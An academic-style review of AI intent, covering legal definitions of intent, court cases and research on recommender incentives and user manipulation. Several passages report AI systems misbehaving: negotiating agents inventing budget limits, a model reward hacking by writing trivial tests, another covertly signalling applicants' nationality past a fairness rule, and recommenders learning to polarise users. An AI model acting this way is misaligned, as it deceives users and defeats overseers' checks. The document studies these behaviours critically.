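When people say that a robot "knew" or "meant" something, they may believe that it has a mind, or they may be speaking figuratively, as when they say a car "doesn't want to start". To find out which, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people spoke only figuratively of robots knowing things, they should have preferred the second or third statement for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

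The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. In half the versions, the story stated that "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that Jarvis knew were partly repeating what they had read. Participants could also agree with all four statements at once, and apparently treated them as much the same. Ratings for "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97, which suggests that many people ignored the punctuation.

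Another interpretation is that people may mean literally that a robot or a company had the information and acted on it, without crediting either with a mind like their own. In the same experiment, participants were about as willing to say that the subcontractor, Jarvis Ltd., knew of the pollution as that the employee did, and few of them can have thought that a company has experiences. *The Group Knobe Effect* likewise reports that good and bad side effects change people's willingness to ascribe intentions to groups. This interpretation would also fit another result that Stuart and Kneer cite, in which about 60% of people denied that a particular robot had a mind when asked directly.

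Some ascriptions of intent may be impressions rather than beliefs or figures of speech. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as chasing and fleeing from one another. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in the brain's automatic processing of its face. Such an impression can persist in people who know it is false, just as a straight stick still looks bent in water.

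Asking people for predictions would separate these possibilities better than asking them to choose between words. For example, researchers could have users of a companion app bet on whether the app would still plead with someone who was certain to stay anyway. Users who really believe it pleads to keep people talking should bet that it wouldn't.

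## Intent in law when the actor is an AI

Everyday judgements of intent can change with the wording of a story. Courts need steadier standards, because the same killing may be murder or manslaughter depending on the killer's state of mind. Criminal law therefore divides mental states into grades.

### Grades of intent

The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, has four grades of culpability, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Suppose again that Bob's fire destroys Alice's car. He acts with purpose if destroying the car is his conscious object. He acts with knowledge if he only wants the insurance money but is practically certain that the car will burn. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the car, and negligent if he never thinks about the car although a reasonable person would have. Strict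 liability offences require none of these.

English lawyers use different terms from the Code's. Direct intent is roughly the Code's purpose, and it covers means as well as ends. In a 1960 case, an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor as a way of exposing corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. Oblique intent is roughly the Code's knowledge. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, illustrates it with someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers are virtually certain to die if it explodes. Oblique intent can be enough for murder. Ulterior intent concerns something the person means to do later, as in possessing drugs with intent to supply them.

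Nobody can observe these states directly. The trial judge in *R v Moloney* told the jury, "You cannot take the top of a man's head off," so they had to judge the defendant's intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Courts also treat persistence despite obstacles as a sign of purpose, and sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

Both direct and oblique intent depend on what the defendant foresaw, not on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A 1961 English ruling departed from this by holding that people intend the natural consequences of their actions. The law soon changed back because the ruling had blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

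### What a definition for algorithms needs

Ashton used this body of law to draw up 12 requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. The table gives an example of each requirement and an assessment of the causal definitions, which are Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's from 2018 and the revision by Ward and colleagues.

| Requirement | Example | Do the causal definitions meet it? |
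|---|---|---|
| The agent is aware of the result, or could be | A courier with no idea that a parcel contains drugs does not intend to deliver drugs | Yes |
| The agent could have acted otherwise | Someone having a seizure does not intend to knock over a lamp | Yes |
| The agent acts | Nobody intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket | Yes |
| The agent's action causes the result | A spectator cannot intend a football team's victory | The revision does, but the 2018 definition does not always |
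| The agent foresees that the action can cause the result | Chisholm's nephew did not intend to kill his uncle by running over a pedestrian | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | An assassin who hits a very distant target intended to hit it | Yes |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | The man who bribed the mayor intended to corrupt him | Yes |
| Nearly certain side effects count as obliquely intended | The aircraft bomber obliquely intends the passengers' deaths | No |
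| Intending a future act requires commitment | A man who has only thought about selling his drugs does not yet intend to supply them | In part |
| The agent's own beliefs about causes and probabilities count | Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, intends an explosion | Yes, except for the behavioural version |
| What matters is intent at the time of the act | A man who is later glad that his house burned down by accident did not intend the fire | Yes |
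| Intent does not depend on success | An assassin who misses still intended to kill | The 2018 definition does, but the revision does so only indirectly |

The 2018 definition sometimes fails the causal requirement because, as the case of the sleeping user showed, it can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence. The definitions only partly cover commitment because they don't require an agent to stick to the policy it chooses. The only requirement they fail completely is the one about side effects, which Ward and colleagues accept because they set out to capture only direct intent.

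### Adding oblique intent

Under the causal definitions, the aircraft bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths, because they are a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. A jury could still convict him of murder. Ashton applies the definitions to this case in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) and proposes an addition to cover it.

In Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a result if it intends a different result and is almost certain that the first will follow, either from its action alone or if its plan also succeeds. The second possibility matters if the bomb is unreliable, because the passengers will probably survive but are almost certain to die if the plan works. The standard English jury direction, from *R v Woollin*, requires death to have been a virtual certainty as a result of the defendant's actions, which would exclude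 this case. The Law Commission proposed wording in 1993 that would include it.

The addition fits the causal definitions well because the agent's model already contains the probabilities. It also makes an investigator's job easier, since they have to show that the agent had some goal and what it expected to happen, but not exactly what the goal was. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than as a goal, so oblique intent may be the more useful concept.

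Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. It requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe the result and foresaw that its action could cause it. The agent must also either have aimed at the result or have had an option that was less likely to cause it. That last condition is too easy to meet. Drivers who could have stayed at home know that driving makes an accident more likely, so they would count as directly intending any accident they caused. Ashton defends the condition with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but harm is almost certain in that case, so oblique intent already covers it. A better definition would require an aim, which the causal definitions can identify, and leave side effects to oblique intent.

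Virtual certainty is hard to apply to a product with many users. If a companion app's plea angers 30% of users, its maker can be certain that some users will be angry, but not which ones. Ashton points out that repetition turns even a tiny risk into a near certainty. For instance, a harm that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations has a more than 99.99% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000. But if certainty about unidentified people were enough, every car maker would obliquely intend road deaths. Recklessness suits such cases better because it also depends on whether the risk was justifiable.

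Ashton also defines ulterior intent. An agent has ulterior intent if it is committed to acting in a certain way when a foreseeable situation arises, and would intend the result of that action. A system with a fixed policy could meet this definition as soon as it is deployed. Ashton infers that a system whose policy included a crime would already be committing an offence under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act. But an attempt under the Act requires a step that is "more than merely preparatory", and it is doubtful that deployment qualifies.

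### When no human intended the act

People who use an AI system to commit a crime are guilty, just as they would be with any other tool. Guilt is harder to assign when the system learned the harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. The owner can't be an accessory in that case, because an accessory needs someone else to commit the crime, and under the law an AI can't commit one. Ashton mentions the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project in which a program bought random items from hidden online markets and ended up with Ecstasy tablets. The prosecutor dropped the case once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the tablets.

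Blame may instead fall on whoever was closest to an accident. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists reforms that could make the AI itself responsible, such as widening the definition of intent or granting AI agents legal personhood. Other legal scholars want to keep responsibility with people and companies.

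### Judging the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so a rule that requires intent could leave nobody liable for the harm these programs cause. They propose judging the people and companies behind a program by objective standards, usually by whether they took reasonable care in designing, training and using it.

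Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when someone asks about a person's record. In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a chatbot. They would treat it as a potentially defective product and ask whether the designers had tested it and filtered its output with reasonable care. A person who wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, and then published that material, would have acted with actual malice.

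Ayres and Balkin defend this difference in treatment by explaining that the law requires proof of a speaker's state of mind because people might otherwise avoid saying true and valuable things for fear of being sued. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But its maker can be. A company that was liable for every careless error might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, and users would lose the accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that US law generally applies the same standard whether it is protecting speakers or listeners. But that could equally be a reason to require proof that the company acted with actual malice.

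Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to AI programs "where necessary", by presuming that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption closely resembles the English rule of 1961 and is much broader than oblique intent, because a consequence can be foreseeable without being nearly certain. Under it, the companion app would count as intending to anger the 30% of users who object to its pleas. That might help a court decide whether the company should pay compensation, but it would not show what the app was aiming at.

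### Intent as a tool for assigning responsibility

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, that legal intent was never simply a fact about minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, for example, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' mental states or knowledge to the corporation.

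They therefore separate the question of whether an AI is a legal person from the question of how to attribute its conduct. A court could treat the conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as holding a company to a contract its AI had negotiated, without giving the AI any rights or duties. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
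- whether it persists towards a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- whether people use it in a high-risk setting, such as healthcare, or with vulnerable users.

A system might meet the threshold for intent in tort law, which covers compensation for harm, but not in criminal law. Gervais and Nay would not attribute criminal intent to an AI. They would ask whether the people who deployed it were reckless.

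Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as denying that AI systems can have intentions, but the two proposals are closer than that suggests. Both keep people and companies responsible, and both would sometimes ascribe intent to a program. Gervais and Nay differ mainly in giving more weight to how the AI behaved, but only initiative and persistence are evidence of what a system aims at. Counting opacity towards intent would strengthen the case against a company because nobody understood its product. Opacity is not evidence that the product was pursuing anything, though it may be a good reason to make the company explain what happened.

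They also argue that if developers program a chatbot to maximise session time, and it does so by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is the design goal carried out. But the goal was longer sessions. Exploiting a user's loneliness may have been a means to that goal, and any depression that followed was probably a side effect. The company might still be liable for the depression, but on grounds of knowledge, recklessness or defective design rather than intent.

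### Two experiments with AI agents

Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server with user authentication despite missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The test environment varied the order and severity of these failures across 50 trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it sometimes changed programming language to get around a problem. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were active at once.

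In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer had instructions to minimise cost and secure access to the source code, and the seller had instructions to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement. The agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that did not appear in their instructions, although nobody had told them to mislead each other.

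The coding experiment shows that an agent can change its methods while keeping to its task. But it involved only one task, and seeing no changes of goal in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The experiment also had no comparison group. A simple script that kept retrying the installation would never have changed its goal either, so the agent's changes of method are better evidence of purpose than the fact that it kept the same goal. The researchers could have told some of the agents that a suitable server was already running, in which case an agent working to get one running should have stopped. The high success rate under the worst conditions comes from only some of the 50 trials and may be due to chance.

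The misstatements in the negotiations could matter in court whether or not the agents intended to mislead, because a company is often liable for misrepresentations its agents make within their authority. They are weaker as evidence of intent, since human negotiators often claim limits they don't have and the agents may have been imitating them. One could test this by telling the buyer agent that an arbitrator had already fixed the price. If it still invented a budget ceiling, it would probably not be doing so to lower the price.

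Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested or report how often the misstatements occurred. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed the experiments, ran them and did the first evaluation with "minimal human steering". Gervais and Nay present this as another illustration of AI autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution, since the results depend on how an AI classified what the agents did. They do not state in the paper whether they have commercial interests in the subject.

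The experiments are more useful for judging the people who deploy such agents. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and Gervais and Nay argue that published evidence of persistent or deceptive agents makes it harder for a company to claim it was unaware. That argument would be stronger if the evidence came from tests of the company's own system.

### Court rulings

In 2025 and 2026, courts decided several prominent AI cases without determining what an AI had intended. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users, came closest to doing so. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity, calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory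 purposes", as Mondaq reports in *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, this was because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. The ruling therefore depended on who had acted, not on what anyone had intended. Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, but the users who accessed Amazon's computers may not have known. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, and Amazon can still bring other kinds of claim.

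In cases about harm to users, courts have focused on design. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and in 2025 a federal court allowed his mother's lawsuit to proceed. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that the court relied on alleged defects such as the lack of age checks. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google later settled without admitting liability, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed by addictive features of Instagram and YouTube. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless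 of its content.

A Munich court granted a temporary injunction against Google in 2026 after Google's AI search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, Techdirt reports. A company's knowledge may matter more in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, arguing it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

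An older case, *Quoine v B2C2*, dealt more directly with the state of mind behind a program. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program made sales at about 250 times the market rate. To have the trades declared void, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the other side was mistaken. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. The programmer had set the price nine months earlier so the program could operate safely without market data, and the court found no proof that he had meant to exploit a mistake. This approach would not work for a companion app whose training rewarded longer sessions and so taught it to plead, because no programmer wrote the pleas. A court could still ask what the company knew about the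 reward and the behaviour it was likely to produce.

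## Incentives to influence users and how they differ from intent

A company that rewards its companion app for long sessions gives the app an incentive to keep users talking. The incentive exists as soon as the company chooses the reward, so one can look for it in the design before the app has learned anything. Whether the app intends to keep users talking depends on what it then learns.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

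In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a task as a causal influence diagram, a graph of a causal model. Arrows show which variables directly affect others, and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks.

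An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable *X* if it matters to the agent's utility that its decision affects *X*. More exactly, there must be some action *a* such that

EU(π\*; *X*ₐ) ≠ EU(π\*) for every optimal policy π\*.

The left side is the expected utility when the agent follows π\* but an intervention gives *X* the value it would have had under *a*.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. The user's opinions after seeing the posts are on such a path, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence them. For example, it might show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but they are not on such a path because the recommender can't change them.

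Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing the user's opinions, but would still be rewarded for finding posts the user already wanted.

### A recommender with two periods

A constructed example shows how to test for an incentive and for an intention. A recommender chooses between content that matches a user's taste and polarising content. Matched content earns 0.6 clicks now and 0.6 later. In the first version, polarising content earns 0.5 now but shifts the user's taste, which raises later clicks to 0.9. In the second version, polarising content earns 0.7 now and shifts the user's taste just as much, but the shift doesn't affect later clicks.

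| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Matched content | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Polarising content | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 |
| Matched content, taste shifts anyway | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Polarising content, taste stays the same | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 |

Polarising content is the better choice in both versions. The third row tests whether the recommender intends to shift the user's taste. In the first version, if the recommender knew that the taste would shift anyway, it would switch to matched content, because 1.5 is more than 1.4. It therefore intends the shift. In the second version, it would keep showing polarising content, because 1.2 is less than 1.3, so the shift is a side effect.

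The fourth row tests for an incentive. If the user's taste stayed the same, polarising content would get 0.3 fewer clicks in the first version and the same number in the second. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's taste only in the first version, even though the user ends up equally polarised in both.

### The same graphical test for intention

Ward and colleagues prove that their revised definition of intention has the same graphical test. Their Theorem 10 states that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If the decision can't affect the outcome, or the outcome can't affect the utility, making the outcome certain doesn't improve the alternatives, so a minimal set would leave it out. Conversely, Theorem 11 shows that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose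 the equations and probabilities so that the agent intends the outcome, for instance by making its utility depend only on that outcome.

The shared test is most useful for ruling things out. If designers can show that no path runs through the user's opinions, and the system's own model of the task has no such path either, they can exclude both the incentive and the intention without knowing any of the numbers. Finding a path doesn't prove that either exists. In the second version, a designer might reasonably draw an arrow from taste to later clicks, since taste usually matters, and would need the numbers to find out that it made no difference there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that someone has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram.

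Even a perfectly rational agent can have an incentive without the matching intention, because the formula for an incentive contains "≠" rather than "<", so it requires only that influence over a variable make a difference to the agent's utility, in either direction. Suppose polarising content earns 0.7 clicks now and shifts the user's taste in a way that reduces later clicks to 0.55. Its total of 1.25 still beats the alternative's 1.2, so the recommender shows it. Polarising content would earn 1.3 if the user's taste stayed the same, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over taste. But it doesn't intend the shift, which reduces its clicks. Everitt and colleagues themselves call Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' account of intention more refined, because it picks out only the variables that determine what the best policy does.

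The larger difference is that an incentive is a property of a task and its optimal policies, while an intention is a property of a particular system, which may be far from optimal or may misunderstand its task. There can therefore be an incentive to influence users, an intention to do so, both, or neither.

| | The system intends to shift the user's taste | The system does not intend to shift it |
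|---|---|---|
| The task gives an incentive to shift it | It shows polarising content to get more clicks later | It shows matched content because it never learned that polarising content pays off later |
| The task gives no such incentive | It shows polarising content because of an aim it learned in an earlier task | It shows polarising content for the clicks it gets now |

Someone who inspected only the design would miss the bottom left combination. Suppose a company trains a recommender on the first version, then moves it to a service that counts only immediate clicks. Matched content is now the better choice, by 0.6 to 0.5, and the task no longer rewards changing users' tastes. If the recommender still shows polarising content, but stops for users whose taste has already shifted, that is evidence that it kept the aim of changing tastes from its training. In a real case of this general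 sort, a CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin.

### Hidden incentives

A system may fail to exploit an incentive because its training hides the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Training a recommender only on immediate clicks, for example, should hide any gain from changing its users. A learner may also leave an incentive that is not hidden unused, because it is too weak to discover it or because another behaviour earns more reward.

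They worried mainly that a developer might reveal a hidden incentive by accident. In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agent on the current reward alone, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes had the same effect without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended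 to cooperate in the same rounds where earlier cooperation had raised its reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that users become more interested in the topics they are shown, and that users who like the recommendations visit more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. To prevent this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

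The results are good evidence that the choice of training method can determine whether a system exploits an incentive. They don't show how much real news feeds change people, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. They are weaker evidence of intent, because population-based training favours recommenders whose users have become easier to predict, whether or not those recommenders represent the change in their users. A recommender with no such representation would resemble the model-free agent that presses a lever without connecting it to pellets.

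### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that do learn from delayed rewards. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. Their diagram includes the user's real interests, which the recommender can't observe. For instance, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Recommendations can change these hidden interests, which affect later clicks, so the path that an incentive requires is present.

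Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if the system can influence users' interests and would gain by doing so. They say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

To look for exploitation, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent to make 30 recommendations per user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One simulated user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. They based this rule on research into polarisation on social media.

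The agent learned a strategy with three phases. With left-leaning users, it began by showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which pushed these users further left even though they rarely clicked on them. For the second half of the session, it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and showed centrists what they already liked. The agent also used this strategy with simulated users that were not part of its training.

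The middle phase is the best evidence in this literature that a recommender was acting in order to change the user, because those recommendations made little sense otherwise. The experiment did not include the test for intention, which would start some users at the 75% limit and check whether the agent skipped the middle phase. The simulation was also tiny, and tampering brought little benefit. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training nevertheless led to tampering every time they repeated it. But the small benefit also means that a company might be able to forbid such strategies without losing much.

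The definition of exploiting user tampering is too broad in one respect. Suppose polarising content earns 0.7 now but reduces later clicks to 0.4, for a total of 1.1. A good recommender would show matched content instead, which earns 1.2. If recommendations had no effect on taste, polarising content would earn 1.3, and the recommender would have learned to show that. The two policies differ, so under the definition the recommender exploits user tampering, even though it leaves the user's taste alone.

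Kasirzadeh and Evans also doubt that designers can easily remove the incentive. Rewarding predicted clicks, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, requires a detailed model of what the user likes, and the model goes out of date. A user who became interested in politics on their own would still see few political articles. If designers update the model from the user's behaviour, the recommender can again affect its reward by influencing the user.

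### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general way to remove the reward for influence. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want an engineer to rank them in a reward function. The designer instead rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable *Z*. An action *a* receives the score

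EU(*a*; *Z*₀),

where *Z*₀ is the value *Z* would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

If matched content is the default in the two-period recommender, polarising content in the first version now scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. This is less than the 1.2 for matched content, so the recommender learns to show matched content. In the second version, polarising content still scores 1.3, so the recommender keeps showing it and the user's taste still shifts.

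Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, pushing gains the agent nothing, and it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. By contrast, an agent trained to keep the person's position fixed might even restrain someone who wanted to move. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that a system with no incentive to change users' preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

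In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, path-specific training reduced the drift in users' interests, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% more computing time. Interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The training did not affect how users' loyalty changed. The researchers had chosen not to treat loyalty as delicate because a recommender may fairly earn it through good service.

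The method therefore protects users only if their preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. This condition would fail if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. The designer must also observe preferences to some extent and estimate what they would have been under the default action. Beyond a single step, the designer can't get that estimate from experiments alone, but can get it from a simulation. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral decision.

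Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the resulting agent can be seen as not intending to influence the delicate variable. This is true of an agent that is optimal for the new objective and has no other aims, but it is less certain for a language model, which may retain aims from earlier training that the new objective does not reward.

### Later proposals

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval to remove an agent's incentives to control anything after the current step. The method rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but not for what actually happens later. Using the graphical test, they prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have control incentives over all future states and rewards, while an agent trained with their method can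 have them only over the current ones.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, so that almost any code would pass. The model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. Ordinary training taught it to secretly signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the signalling returned when approval was based on how a fixed copy of the model would have decided the loan, because approval then depended on outcomes again.

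None of these experiments involved changing a user's preferences, so the case for using MONA against user tampering rests on the theorem. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the method does not stop an agent from flattering a user within a single reply or from misleading the overseer who approves its actions. They warn that a model with a trained "character" may pursue aims that its reward does not encourage, the bottom left combination in the table. They add that MONA may prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseers can't understand, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

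*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the influence itself. Designers would compare the user's preferences under the system's policy with what they would be under a baseline policy, then cap both the total difference and the change at any one step. A strict enough cap would rule out polarising content in both versions of the two-period recommender, including the second, where path-specific objectives fail. But changes of mind that the user welcomed would also count towards the cap. Designers would still need a way to measure preferences and a suitable baseline, which the paper acknowledges will depend on the user's culture and stage of life.

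Users may also resist influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences, unlike the passive users in the earlier simulations. In the first version of the two-period recommender, if the shift in taste takes hold with probability *q*, polarising content earns 1.1 + 0.3*q*. This is more than the 1.2 from matched content only if *q* is greater than 1/3. Below that threshold, an optimal recommender would show matched content. It would still have an instrumental control incentive over taste, because it would earn more if it could shift the user's taste while showing matched content.

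*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individual users to populations. It warns that a system tied closely to people's past preferences will serve them worse as society changes. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on a fixed model of the user, but less of a problem for path-specific objectives that use an up-to-date estimate of how preferences would have developed without the system's influence.

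### The incentive in a companion app

For the companion app, the relevant path runs from the plea to the user's decision to stay, and from that decision to the reward. De Freitas and colleagues provided evidence for the first step when they found that people sent more messages after a plea than after a plain goodbye. Expressions of romantic interest may have a similar effect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations in its logs continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and invited more romance.

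The second arrow, from the user's decision to the model's reward, depends on how the company trained the model. A company that earns more from longer sessions has an incentive to prolong them, but its model has one only if session length, or something that depends on it, affected the model's reward. If the company trained the model only on ratings of single replies by people who were not its users, the user's decision to stay did not affect the reward. The company would then have an incentive that the model lacked, and a regulator could check this by asking what the company rewarded in training.

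## Whether manipulating or deceiving users requires intent

Suppose a company trained a companion app by rewarding longer sessions. This gave the app an incentive to keep users talking, and its pleas for them to stay have that effect. Some people would already call this manipulation. Others would say that a system manipulates someone only if it intends to.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

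*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation by whether they refer to incentives, intent, covertness or harm. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

On one account, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward or reduces its error in training. A model that learned to copy manipulative characters from novels therefore had an incentive to write manipulative text, even though its training did not reward influencing readers. An incentive is not enough for manipulation. It is not strictly necessary either, because an untrained network could produce manipulative text by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

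Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They include this condition to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. They stress that attributing intent in this sense implies nothing about a system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

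Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when a person knows about the influence and accepts it, and coercion when the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. The companion's plea fits neither category well. A user may see what the plea is doing, resent it and stay anyway, although nothing stops them from closing the app. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, mention guilt trips as a standard example of manipulation that the victim can recognise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a goal that is hidden from the user. That suits the plea better, because the user can see the words but not a revenue target behind them, though many users could guess that the company wants them to stay.

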